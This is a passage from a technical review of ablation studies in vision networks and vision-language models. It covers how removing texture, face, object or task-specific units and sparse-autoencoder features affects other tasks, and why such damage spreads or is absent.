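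This suggests that a channel's strong responses mostly carry structure and its weak ones mostly texture. Switching off the whole channel would remove both, which could be why Islam and colleagues saw outlines get worse when they removed texture units. The rise in shape answers may not mean the network got better at recognising shape. Kim and colleagues point out that the share of shape answers can also rise when a network only gets worse at recognising texture.

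A network's performance on smoothed pictures therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will work without its texture units. It might perform well on smoothed pictures but do badly without those units, because they also help to find edges. Or it might fail to recognize zebras without visible stripes but still perform well after losing one stripe unit, because other units also detect stripes.

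Running both tests on the same feature would help. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for parts of aircraft. It blurs the image region where a sparse autoencoder's entry is most active, blurs a random region for comparison, and separately suppresses the entry inside the network. The same design could work for texture detectors.

### Texture features in transformers

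Islam and colleagues did their removals in convolutional networks, but transformers also carry information about texture. *HiPerViT* (2026) trained linear read-outs on different layers of DINOv2 to recognise Cimpoi and colleagues' 47 textures. Accuracy rose with depth, with a gap of about 34 percentage points between layers. So texture is easy to read out linearly from the late layers, which many read-outs take as input.

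The closest experiment to removing texture detectors is by Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. Some patches in DINOv2, mostly in the background, have unusually large activations. A newer version of the model largely avoids this by adding registers, which are extra slots for information that don't belong to any patch. Varma and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the unusual patches and another on the registers, then used a language model that can read images to describe what activated each autoencoder's entries. It mostly described textures and backgrounds for the unusual patches, and more objects and other high-level concepts for the registers.

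For each picture, they then set the five most active entries to zero and measured how far the network's representation moved from the original. Its similarity to the original fell by 0.31% for the unusual patches and by 48.17% for the registers. This doesn't show that texture features are dispensable, because they chose the entries for being active, not for detecting texture. Only about one patch in 42 is unusual, so changing those patches may hardly affect a measure taken over the whole picture. The two figures also come from different versions of the model, since the version with registers has few unusual patches.

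The large figure for registers is also doubtful. Removing the five least active entries had almost the same effect (47.05%), so the choice of features to remove made little difference. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) compares setting registers to zero with replacing them with their average, random noise or registers from other images. As its title indicates, zeroing exaggerates how much the network depends on what the registers contain. Zeroing 300 texture units in ResNet-50 could mislead in the same way, although zero is a more common value there because the units' outputs pass through ReLU.

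Varma and colleagues measured changes in the representation but not accuracy on any task, and even a small shift can make a network confuse two similar classes. No one yet seems to have switched off a transformer's texture features and then tested it on several tasks.

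## What happens to a second task when the first task's units are removed?

Removing the units most important to one task can leave a second task mostly intact if the tasks are very different and the units come from a late layer. Removing such units from early layers harms both tasks. The clearest evidence comes from a network that recognises faces and objects. These tasks are much more different from each other than the outlining and labelling in Islam and colleagues' experiment, so a loss on one doesn't necessarily mean a loss on the other.

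### Faces and objects in one network

Some regions of the human brain respond mainly to faces. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network would divide its work in a similar way if nothing in its design encouraged it to. They began with networks trained to recognise either faces or objects. Each kind did badly at the other's task, so the features that suit one task don't suit the other well.

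They then trained a single VGG-16 on both tasks. It had to tell apart 1,714 people and 423 categories of object, using the same 13 convolutional layers for both. To find out which units each task relied on, they used this procedure on the convolutional layers:

1. Remove each unit of the layer in turn and record how much the loss on face recognition rises.
2. Leave out the unit that raises the loss most, and repeat the search among the remaining units. This "greedy" procedure ranks the units by their importance for faces.
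3. Remove the top 20% of the ranking and measure performance on both faces and objects.
4. Do the same with a ranking for objects.

The repetition in step 2 helps when two units do the same job. After one is removed, removing the other hurts performance more, so the remaining unit moves up the ranking.

Each layer yields four losses, which Dobs and colleagues combined into a segregation index. Write $\Delta_A^B$, as before, for the loss on task $A$ after removing the units most important to task $B$. With $F$ for faces and $O$ for objects, the index is

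$$\frac12\left(\frac{\Delta_F^F-\Delta_O^F}{\Delta_F^F+\Delta_O^F}+\frac{\Delta_O^O-\Delta_F^O}{\Delta_O^O+\Delta_F^O}\right).$$

Both fractions compare the intended damage with the collateral damage. They have the same form as Morcos and colleagues' class selectivity, with losses in place of activations. If the loss is 70% on the task whose units were removed and 10% on the other task, the fraction is (70 − 10)/(70 + 10), or 0.75. Equal losses give 0, and a removal with no collateral damage gives 1. A value of 1/3 means the intended damage was twice the collateral damage.

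The early layers showed little segregation. The index was above 1/3 from the sixth convolutional layer onwards and reached 0.75 in the last. Many units ranked near the top of both lists in early layers, but few did in late ones. Scholte and colleagues also found that their tasks separated towards the output.

Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, report some of the accuracies behind the last layer's index. Removing the face units cut face accuracy from 92.54% to 30.45%, or about 62 points (the paper prints 59.8). Removing the object units cut object accuracy from 52.34% to 21.19%, or 31 points. At an index of 0.75, the other task loses about a seventh as much. If that ratio holds in both directions, removing the face units lowered object accuracy by roughly 9 points, and removing the object units lowered face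 accuracy by 4 or 5. These are only estimates, but 9 points would be a sixth of the network's object accuracy, so damage to the other task was probably not negligible even in the most segregated layer.

The index has two weaknesses. It doesn't reflect the size of the damage, so losses of 7% and 1% also give 0.75. It is also close to zero whenever a removal ruins both tasks, because accuracy can't fall below zero. Losses of 90% and 85%, for example, give only 0.03. Removing units from early layers can ruin both tasks because every later layer depends on them, so early layers may look less segregated than they are.

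The overlap between the rankings doesn't have that problem, so it is better evidence that the tasks share early units. But some overlap would occur by chance. The last layer has 512 units, and two random selections of 20% (102 units each) would have about 20 in common.

### Which pairs of tasks separate

Giving a network two sets of answers isn't enough to make it divide its units between them. When Dobs and colleagues trained a network on two tasks that randomly mixed faces and objects, the segregation index was only 0.01. Networks trained on food and objects, or on cars and objects, developed some segregation, but less than the network trained on faces and objects.

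Cars may be a weaker case because recognising them takes features that are useful for objects in general. In *CNNs reveal the computational implausibility of the expertise hypothesis*, Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs (2023) tested the idea that the brain's face regions actually handle any fine distinction a person has practised, such as telling car models apart. Networks trained on general object categories were a better starting point for such distinctions than networks trained on faces. A car-model read-out added to the face-and-object network would therefore probably depend more on the object units than on the face units, and removing the object units would impair it more.

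We can calculate a rough version of the index for texture and shape units from Islam and colleagues' results. Removing the texture units eliminated 30% of the trained network's advantage on naming classes and 19% of its advantage on outlines. Removing the shape units eliminated 29% and 40%. If we treat naming as the texture units' own task and outlining as the shape units' own task, the two fractions are 0.22 and 0.16, and the index is 0.19. This is well below 1/3, although the units came from the last stage of the network. The comparison is loose, because Islam and colleagues chose units by what they respond to, while Dobs and colleagues chose them by the damage from removing them. But we should expect two tasks that need much of the same information to score low.

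Units can also separate when a network is trained without labels, as in Prince and colleagues' AlexNet. Switching off its face, body, scene or word units gave four almost unrelated patterns of damage across ImageNet's classes. The correlation between two groups' patterns averaged 0.02, and was −0.21 for faces and scenes. Removing the body units mostly harmed recognition of animals and clothing, while removing the word units harmed recognition of insects and objects such as padlocks and wallets. The groups shared no units by design, which makes separate damage more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since different units can serve the same classes.

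Prince and colleagues also silenced the face units in only the first five layers. The sixth layer's response to faces then fell strongly relative to its response to other pictures. Face units in later layers therefore seem to depend on those in earlier layers.

Other networks may divide their work much less. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small networks from two groups of neurons, called modules, with limited connections between them. In the basic version, each module received a picture of one handwritten digit and had to recognise it, and it needed to know only whether the other digit was odd or even. Specialisation was weak with 25 neurons per module and about 11% of the possible connections between modules in place, even though this task should favour a clean division of labour. Specialisation rose sharply only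 with far fewer connections.

Specialisation also depended on the data. The modules did not specialise when the two digits were usually the same, and they specialised more when their pictures came from different datasets, such as digits and letters. When both modules saw both digits, which is closer to how a backbone works, they specialised less, and the specialisation appeared mainly when one module alone was too small to recognise both digits.

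Faces and objects may separate even in a network as large as VGG-16 because they differ so much. For a more similar pair of tasks, such as outlining objects and estimating depth, Béna and Goodman's results suggest that a large backbone is less likely to keep the units separate. However, those results come from digits, which are very different from photographs, and nobody seems to have measured the segregation index for outlining and depth estimation.

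### Choosing units by response or by damage

Dobs and colleagues chose units by how much damage removing them caused, but researchers find texture detectors by what activates them. Lado and Dobs (2025) studied the same face-and-object network in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* and found that the two methods can pick very different units. They ranked the units of the last convolutional layer by four standard measures of how selectively a unit responds to faces, then compared these rankings with the ranking by damage to face recognition.

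The four measures agreed poorly with the damage ranking. The best was a simple index that compares a unit's response to faces with its response to other pictures, and its correlation with the damage ranking had an absolute value of only 0.29. The other three ranked the units much like one another but differently from both the index and the damage ranking.

The selective units carried information about faces. Lado and Dobs took 96 units chosen by each measure and trained a read-out on each set's activations to recognise 100 people. All four sets worked about equally well. Apparently, many units carried this information, but the network didn't rely on each of them in proportion to its selectivity.

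The same could easily be true of texture. A unit at the top of a list of stripe detectors might matter little to any task, and far less than a unit that responds to stripes among several other things.

### Retraining after the removal

The losses described so far are from networks whose remaining weights were left unchanged after the units were removed. Miao and Dobs retrained the face-and-object network after removing the units most important for a task from the last convolutional layer. In one version, they removed the units only at the start, so retraining could rebuild them. In another, they kept the units switched off throughout retraining. They also varied whether the network retrained on one task or both.

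Face recognition returned to its original level or better whenever the retraining included faces, even with the face units off throughout. The network also recovered fully on both tasks with both groups of units off. The two groups share few units, so together they make up nearly 40% of the layer.

The lasting damage to object recognition came from retraining on faces alone. When Miao and Dobs removed the face units and retrained the network this way, its accuracy on objects fell. Retraining changes weights that both tasks use, and here it did not penalize errors on objects. An engineer who removes a detector and retrains on only some of the tasks could therefore harm a task that the removal had not harmed.

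Miao and Dobs removed the original groups of units again after retraining to see what they now did. When the first removal had applied only at the start of retraining, removing the object units again harmed object recognition about as much as it had originally, so retraining had evidently returned these units to their old role. The face units regained more of their old role when the network retrained on both tasks than when it retrained on faces alone. Miao and Dobs suggest that competition between tasks makes a network rely more on specialised units, and that reusing the object units may be the quickest way to relearn the harder task.

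Because the face units stayed off during retraining, other units had to take over face recognition. The object units were obvious candidates, but removing them after retraining reduced object recognition about as much as it had before. Miao and Dobs conclude that the network had not reused them for faces. This evidence is indirect, because a unit could take on faces and remain just as important for objects. A more direct test would be to remove the object units from the retrained network and measure how much face recognition declines.

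Miao and Dobs also didn't identify the units that had become important for faces. The recovery could depend on a new group of face units in the same layer or on small changes throughout the network, and some of the remaining units may already have held the necessary information.

### Four tasks in one vision-language model

Wang and colleagues also switched off the neurons they had ranked highest in LLaVA and Qwen for answering questions, reading text, writing captions and matching captions to pictures. These models have no separate head for each task, and only the instruction changes between tasks. They ranked the neurons using 7,000 pictures and tested the effects of removal on 3,000 others.

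These neurons are in the language part of the model and are not texture detectors, so the experiment can show how removing one task's neurons affects another task, but not what happens when the part that processes the picture loses a detector.

Switching off the top 1% of neurons for a task lowered the score on that task by an average of 18.4% in LLaVA and 21.9% in Qwen. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it by 1.2% and 2.0%. These are percentages of the original score, so the drop in LLaVA's accuracy on questions from 65.2% to 47.4% counts as a loss of 27.3%.

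Wang and colleagues then grouped the neurons by which of the four lists they were on. The table gives the percentage loss on each task after switching off some of these groups, with LLaVA's figure before Qwen's. Negative numbers are improvements, and a dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Neurons on the lists for | Questions | Reading text | Captions | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 5.9 / 14.8 | 1.5 / 1.9 | 1.5 / 2.1 | 1.3 / 0.6 |
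| Reading text only | −0.5 / −3.4 | 6.5 / 9.2 | −0.4 / −0.9 | −0.6 / −0.3 |
| Captions only | 0.5 / 2.4 | −2.0 / −3.8 | 6.2 / 7.4 | −0.2 / 0.1 |
| Matching only | 0.3 / 2.0 | −2.3 / −2.7 | −2.7 / −2.9 | 2.7 / 1.8 |
| Questions and matching | 10.7 / 26.0 | – | – | 6.3 / 3.4 |
| Questions and reading text | 1.3 / 3.9 | 9.8 / 12.5 | – | – |
| Questions, reading text and captions | 1.4 / 4.8 | 3.1 / 3.8 | 14.3 / 16.1 | – |
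| All four tasks | 1.4 / 4.1 | 0.2 / 3.9 | 3.9 / 5.3 | 1.2 / 1.0 |

Removing neurons that were on only one list did little harm to other tasks. Of the 24 effects on other tasks in the first four rows, 13 are improvements, and the largest loss is 2.4%. Oddly, in Qwen, removing the neurons listed only for matching hurt question answering slightly more than it hurt matching.

Each task shares seven groups of neurons with other tasks. In both models, only one of the seven did more damage to the task when removed than the task's own specific neurons did. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that shared neurons matter more than task-specific ones is therefore true only of the most damaging shared group for each task, and choosing the worst of seven groups favours the shared neurons.

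Comparing total damage favours the task-specific neurons, because most of the listed neurons were specific to one task and the shared groups were generally much smaller. The most damaging shared groups probably did more harm with fewer neurons. Removing random groups of the same size as these shared groups reduced performance by at most 2.3%. A few small groups of shared neurons seem unusually important, but sharing alone seems a poor sign of importance, because removing the neurons on all four lists damaged every task less than removing that task's specific neurons did.

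A group of neurons can also be on two tasks' lists but matter much more to one of them. Removing the neurons shared by the question and text-reading tasks lowered performance by 9.8% and 12.5% on reading, but by only 1.3% and 3.9% on questions. Removing the neurons shared by the question and matching tasks substantially lowered performance on both.

For the other tasks, removing a group of units shared by two tasks did the most damage, but captioning lost most when the group it shared with both question answering and text reading was removed. Wang and colleagues suspected that the writing in their pictures was responsible, so they covered it and tested captioning again. The loss from removing the three-task group fell from 14.3% to 4.4% in LLaVA and from 16.1% to 7.7% in Qwen. Removing the group shared only by question answering and captioning now did more damage (11.0% in LLaVA and 13.3%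 in Qwen).

The measured damage from removing a shared unit depends on the test pictures as well as the tasks. If few of the pictures show striped surfaces, for example, removing a stripe detector could appear harmless even for a task that needs the detector on other pictures.

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) uses "shared" in the other sense, for neurons that are active both in a language model and in a related model that also takes images as input. Switching these neurons off in three vision-language models reduced accuracy on MathVista, a set of math problems with images, to zero. Switching off the same number of random neurons did notably less damage. The paper presents this as evidence that the neurons are specific to reasoning. However, accuracy could also have fallen to zero because the models stopped producing usable answers, in which case performance on almost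 any task would have suffered.

### Removing larger parts, or directions instead of units

Tasks seem to separate less when researchers remove larger parts of a network. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) ranked the attention heads in four video transformers by how much they mattered for recognising actions, then removed whole heads and tested the models on that task and three other video tasks. In one model, V-JEPA, removing the less important half of the heads hardly changed performance on any of the four tasks, whereas removing the most important heads first made accuracy drop quickly on all of them. In all four models, removing the top quarter of heads also substantially reduced accuracy on the tasks not used in the ranking.

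This shows that the tasks rely on many of the same heads, but it doesn't rule out specialised ones. The experiment compares heads that matter for actions with heads that don't. Dobs and colleagues' design would also require ranking the heads for a second task, to see whether removing that task's heads spares action recognition.

Removing pieces smaller than a unit can reveal a separation between tasks that removing whole units does not. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) trained small recurrent networks on tasks from neuroscience, including two that share no computation. The result depended on the activation function, which turns a neuron's summed input into its output. With softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, 74% of the neurons specialised in one of the two tasks. Removing each task's neurons mainly harmed that task, with a score of 0.59 on an index of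 how separate the damage is.

With tanh, an S-shaped activation function that also allows negative outputs, only 30% of the neurons specialised, and most contributed about equally to both tasks. Analysing single neurons showed no division between the tasks, but removing certain directions in the activations, each a weighted mixture of neurons, harmed mainly one task. The index was 0.37 when the directions had to be at right angles to one another and 0.47 without that restriction. Two tasks can therefore use all the same units but different information, so removing a direction might avoid damage that removing a unit would cause.

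Training can also encourage separation. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) trained a small network on five arithmetic rules, such as $a+b$ and $ab$, while pushing it to use few connections. When the parts selected for one rule ran alone, they kept much of the accuracy on that rule and did worse on the others. Both papers use small networks that don't process images. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 use ReLU, so they may behave more like the softplus networks, with much of the separation already visible in single units. This would need testing directly on texture detectors.

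## Why does damage spread, and why is it sometimes absent?

Suppose that switching off a stripe unit makes a network worse at both naming animals and finding pedestrian crossings. This may be because both tasks need to detect stripes, because the unit also carries an unrelated feature that one of the tasks needs, or because the value that replaced the unit's output disrupts later layers. If accuracy hardly changes instead, the tasks may not need to detect stripes, or a second stripe unit may still detect them.

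### Three causes of the same loss

If both tasks use the stripe detector, removing it should lower accuracy on both tasks for pictures with stripes, and so should editing the stripes out of those pictures.

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units, so features overlap within units. Fel and colleagues credit this account to Elhage and colleagues (2022). For example, a unit might respond strongly to stripes and more weakly to flowers. Switching it off would harm a task that requires recognising flowers, even if stripes are useless for it. The losses would occur on pictures of flowers, and editing stripes out of pictures wouldn't reproduce them.

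The loss can also be an artefact of the removal. Later layers learned from the activations that occurred in training, and removing a unit can give them combinations that never occurred there. Pochinkov and colleagues, in their comparison of ablation methods, divide the damage into the loss of the neuron's information and the noise from unusual activations. Replacing the neuron's activation with any constant removes the same information, so if the loss depends heavily on which constant is used, much of it is probably noise.

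| Cause | Pictures on which zeroing the unit harms the second task | Effect of editing out the stripes | Effect of another constant value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks need stripes | Pictures with stripes | Harms both tasks | Most of the loss remains |
| An unrelated feature shares the unit | Pictures with the other feature | Spares the second task | Most of the loss remains |
| Artefact | Any picture in which the unit was active | Spares the second task | The loss changes markedly |

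A single loss can have more than one of these causes. With ReLU units, the search can start from the images that activated the unit, because zeroing it doesn't change the network's output on the others.

### Three features in two units

The smallest useful example of superposition has two units and three features, which point in directions 120° apart:

- stripes: $(1,\ 0)$
- fur: $(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$
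- wheels: $(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$

A picture with fur produces the activations listed for fur in the two units, and a picture with several features produces the sum of those features' activations. A later layer reads out a feature by multiplying each unit's activation by the feature's number for that unit and adding the two products. The table shows the read-outs before and after setting the first unit to zero.

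| Picture contains | Stripes, fur, wheels before | Stripes, fur, wheels after |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1, −½, −½ | 0, 0, 0 |
| Fur | −½, 1, −½ | 0, ¾, −¾ |
| Wheels | −½, −½, 1 | 0, −¾, ¾ |
| Fur and wheels | −1, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 |
| Stripes and fur | ½, ½, −1 | 0, ¾, −¾ |

Before the removal, when only one feature is present, its read-out is 1 and the other two read-outs are negative. A ReLU can set the negative values to zero, so the arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

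Zeroing the first unit erases stripes, but it also lowers the read-outs of fur and wheels from 1 to ¾. For fur, the calculation is

$$\left(0,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)\cdot\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)=\tfrac34 .$$

Whether this changes an answer depends on the next layer's threshold. The layer still detects fur if its threshold is 0.7, but misses it if the threshold is 0.8. In a picture with both fur and wheels, both features vanish. But in a picture with stripes and fur, the read-out for fur rises from ½ to ¾ because the stripes no longer interfere with it.

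Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it. This can do less damage than zeroing a unit, but it doesn't guarantee a clean removal. The direction for stripes is $(1, 0)$, so removing it is the same as zeroing the first unit. Removing the direction for fur erases fur and lowers stripes and wheels to ¾. Zeroing the second unit is worse, because it lowers fur and wheels to ¼ each and makes them impossible to tell apart.

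If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of $c$, removing one lowers the other's read-out from 1 to $1-c^2$. When they are 120° apart, $c$ is −½ and the read-out falls to ¾. At a similarity of 0.1, it falls only to 0.99, so removing a direction does little harm to features that are nearly at right angles to it. Fel and colleagues found that the directions in DINOv2's dictionary are further from right angles than the theory's ideal, and that some pairs are much more alike than others.

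The same arithmetic applies to units. If a feature's direction has length 1 and a weight of $w$ on some unit, removing that unit lowers the feature's read-out to $1-w^2$ of its original value. A feature spread evenly over DINOv2's 768 activations would lose only 0.13% of its read-out if one were removed. Superposition can therefore spread the damage over many features and make it too small to notice in any of them.

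### Zero, mean and resampled values

Pochinkov and colleagues switched off a random half of the attention neurons in a vision transformer. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.3% to 48.7%, whether they replaced each neuron's output with zero or with its mean. Most of these neurons vary symmetrically around zero, so their means are close to zero. When they instead used the neurons' outputs on images of random pixels, accuracy fell to 39.3%.

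A ReLU unit's mean output is above zero if the unit is ever active. A stripe unit that is rarely active usually outputs zero, so fixing it at its mean gives the network a faint stripe signal for every picture. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their mean did more damage to their convolutional networks than setting them to zero.

Resampling from ordinary pictures gives each unit a realistic value, but it brings in content from the wrong picture and tends to change the activations more. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, note that two independent values differ from each other by about √2 times as much as one value differs from the mean. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead starts with the mean as the replacement value and adjusts it to minimize the model's loss. The remaining damage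 is a better estimate of how much the lost information mattered.

Kousar and Zia also tested whether the damage depends on what is lost or only on the size and location of the change. In MambaVision, a network that combines attention with another method of passing information between patches, they replaced a block's output with its mean and recorded how much this changed each channel. They then applied the same changes, shuffled among the channels. The shuffled change was equally large and entered the network at the same point, but was unrelated to what the block had computed.

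In the smallest MambaVision, removing the most damaging block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled change lowered it by 1.29. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the two kinds of change differed by less than 0.02 points. The ranking of the blocks by damage therefore mostly reflects how sensitive the network is at each position. The removed content mattered more in DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, where the real removal lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one. But in its first layer the shuffled change lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and the real one by only 1.4, so shuffling can be an unusually damaging control.

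This kind of comparison would help with texture units. Islam and colleagues removed equal numbers of texture, shape and residual units, but some units are more active than others, so the three removals may have changed the activations by different amounts. In a ReLU layer, the shuffled version would also have to avoid negative outputs, which would introduce another artefact.

### Duplicate detectors

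Suppose a network has two stripe units. Each outputs 1 for pictures of zebras and 0 for pictures of horses, and the network answers "zebra" if their sum is above ½. Its accuracy is 100%. Removing one unit lowers the sum for a zebra from 2 to 1, which is still above ½, so accuracy stays at 100%. Removing both makes every answer "horse", and accuracy drops to 50% if half the pictures are of zebras. Someone who tests the units only one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although the network needs at least one of them to recognize zebras.

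*Neuron Shapley* (2020) corrects for this by scoring a convolutional filter on how much it adds to many different subsets of the others. Let $V(S)$ be the accuracy when only the units in $S$ are on. With two units, the score of the first is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[V(\{1\})-V(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[V(\{1,2\})-V(\{2\})\big].$$

In the zebra example, each of the two units scores ½ · 50 + ½ · 0 = 25 points. Large networks have too many subsets to test all of them, so *Neuron Shapley* estimates the scores from a sample.

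Testing units one at a time can also exaggerate their importance. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes two units that identify the class only together, because the class depends on whether their outputs are equal. Removing either one reduces accuracy to chance, so each appears to contribute the full 50 percentage points.

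Real networks contain cases like the zebra example. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found a pair of units in a network for handwritten digits. The network still recognised all the sixes when either unit was removed alone, but misclassified more than half of them when both were removed. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) removed a group of 21 attention heads from the vision-language model Qwen-VL 7B. For 85.5% of the answers that changed, removing just one of the heads would not have been enough to change them. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

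Removing larger parts together can also do much more damage than removing them separately. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks of the smallest MambaVision, the loss was 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the six separate losses. However, shuffled changes also did more damage together than separately. When they shuffled all the blocks within a stage in the same way, so that the changes still reinforced one another, the joint loss was 7.8 points, or 2.5 times the sum. For most pairs of blocks they tested this way, the shuffled changes accounted for nearly all of the extra damage. A joint loss greater than the sum of the single losses is therefore weak evidence of duplication unless it also exceeds the joint loss from a matched control.

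Removing a unit can be harmless even if no other unit duplicates it, because the next layer may not use its output. *Frivolous Units* (2019) therefore distinguishes redundant units, which repeat what others compute, from prunable ones, which the network can lose without harm. Some parts even make results worse. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed the 144 attention heads of a CLIP image encoder one at a time and found that removing a single head improved its image retrieval by up to 1.2%, though this is the best of 144 attempts.

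Dropout during training encourages duplication, since a network that randomly loses units does better if it stores the same information in several of them. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that training should produce only enough copies to survive the dropout rate. They tested this on handwritten digits with rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Removing units up to the rate used in training reduced accuracy only slightly. Beyond that rate, networks that had memorised random labels soon failed. Networks trained on correct labels kept much more of their accuracy, and did about equally well at all three rates, so their robustness can't come from dropout alone. In a network trained with dropout, removing a smaller share of units than the dropout rate is a weak test of what the network depends on.

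*Object recognition in primates* (Quaia and Krauzlis, 2024) models V1, the first visual area of the cortex, with 7,088 fixed filters that are close to texture detectors. Each filter responds to stripes of one width and orientation at one place in the picture. A linear classifier used the filters' outputs to distinguish faces from other things, and was right about 82% of the time on blurred backgrounds.

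Quaia and Krauzlis trained the classifier 100 times on different halves of the images. The weights for 406 filters had the same sign every time, and those filters alone were enough to match the full model. Yet removing them lowered accuracy only slightly, as did removing the 1,686 filters whose weights had the same sign in at least 90 runs. Removing all filters for one of the four stripe widths also did little harm, but removing those for the two narrowest widths together did more.

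Much of this redundancy comes from the design, which repeats each filter at overlapping positions. Removing a filter at some positions leaves its copies at neighbouring positions in place, whereas switching off a convolutional channel removes the filter everywhere. Quaia and Krauzlis also retrained the classifier after each removal, and the original classifier might have done much worse without the removed filters.

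### Compensation in later layers

A later layer can offset part of the damage even if it contains no copy of the missing detector. Its weights stay the same, but its output changes in response to the altered input. Most research on this "self-repair" concerns language models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found incomplete self-repair for many attention heads, particularly in later layers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for the components responsible for repair by removing the main ones first, then testing which others have become important. The greedy ranking by Dobs and colleagues works on the same principle.

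Some apparent repair may not involve a backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), also about language models, suggests that a later part may always counteract an earlier one in proportion to its output. Suppose that a stripe unit adds 1 to the score for "zebra" and a later unit subtracts 0.3 times the stripe unit's output. Removing the stripe unit then lowers the score by only 0.7, because the subtraction also stops, but it looks as if a backup had restored the other 0.3. Reducing the stripe unit's output in steps would help distinguish this effect from a backup, because the subtraction shrinks in proportion, while a backup might switch on only below a certain level.

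There are fewer measurements in vision transformers. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) swapped the direction that encodes depth at one layer and measured the effect in later layers. A swap at layer 8 kept 76% of its effect one layer later and 18% at layer 12. A swap at layer 1 kept only 12% at layer 2. The paper concludes that each layer partly overwrites the depth signal and recomputes it from the rest of the activations. If so, removing a depth direction from an early layer might hardly affect the final depth estimate, though the experiment swapped information rather than removing it.

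*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) found that the language half of LLaVA 13B, a vision-language model, can compensate for a weakened image encoder. It disabled attention in the last 6, 12, 18 and finally all 24 layers of the encoder. The language half could still identify parts of objects, but it did so in later layers as more attention was disabled. A small read-out attached directly to the image encoder would lack this compensation, so the same removal could harm its depth map but leave the language half's written answer intact.

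Other transformers tolerate large losses without clear evidence of compensation. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that ViT-L, a large vision transformer, lost little accuracy when up to 25% of the features entering a block were missing, whereas ResNet-50 lost a lot of accuracy when features were missing in its early layers. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) removed a fifth of the blocks from the largest DINOv2 with a relative loss of less than 1%. They looked for blocks whose output was almost the same as their input, so there may have been little to compensate for.

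### Removing sparse-autoencoder features

In the example with three features, a sparse autoencoder could in principle do better than removing a direction. Removing the stripe direction changes the activations for every picture, including those with only fur. Removing the autoencoder's stripe entry subtracts that direction only in proportion to how active the entry is. If the entry is zero on a picture of fur, the read-out for fur stays at 1. If it is 1 on a picture with stripes and fur, the subtraction leaves the activations for fur alone. How clean real removals are depends on how accurately the entries measure their features, and nobody seems to have directly compared the side effects of removing entries with those of removing units in a vision model.

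Entries seem to match meaningful groups of classes better than single activations do. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for features of DINOv2 that were active on almost all the classes under one heading, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and on no others. They found 479 among 491,520 entries, compared with 6 among the same number of random directions and none among 61,440 original activations. They didn't remove any of these features, so the result doesn't show that removing them would have fewer side effects.

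Removing a single entry often has little effect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* suppressed eight entries one at a time, each on the 50 pictures that activated it most. The predicted aircraft never changed, although the evidence for the right one sometimes weakened slightly. The removals may have been clean, or other entries may have carried the same information. A lack of side effects is therefore weak evidence of a clean removal unless performance on the intended target also drops.

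The damage also depends on how the autoencoder was trained. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a read-out on an autoencoder's entries to recognise actions in videos, then zeroed the entries with the largest weights. With a standard autoencoder, zeroing the top 50 lowered accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while zeroing 50 random entries made no difference. With a variant that encouraged entries to stay active from one frame to the next, zeroing only the top 10 lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%. The same information can therefore look duplicated across many entries or concentrated in a few, depending on the autoencoder.

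In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether removals are repeatable. Li trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points and paired each entry with the most similar one in another autoencoder, using each entry only once. Li then removed the two entries separately and compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Only 12% of pairs passed in the sixth layer of DINOv2 and 41% in a late layer of SigLIP, compared with 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a dictionary half as large.

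Entries can point in similar directions and still fail this test, because they may be active on different patches. At the layer itself, the squared difference between what two entries contribute, relative to the first entry's contribution, is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the similarity of their directions, $\rho$ the similarity of their activations across patches, and $r$ the ratio of the overall sizes of their activations. The limit for passing is 0.25. Two equally strong entries with $c$ and $\rho$ both at 0.9 score 0.38, so they fail although they look very much alike. Someone who removes "the stripe feature" may therefore get different side effects from another training run of the same autoencoder.

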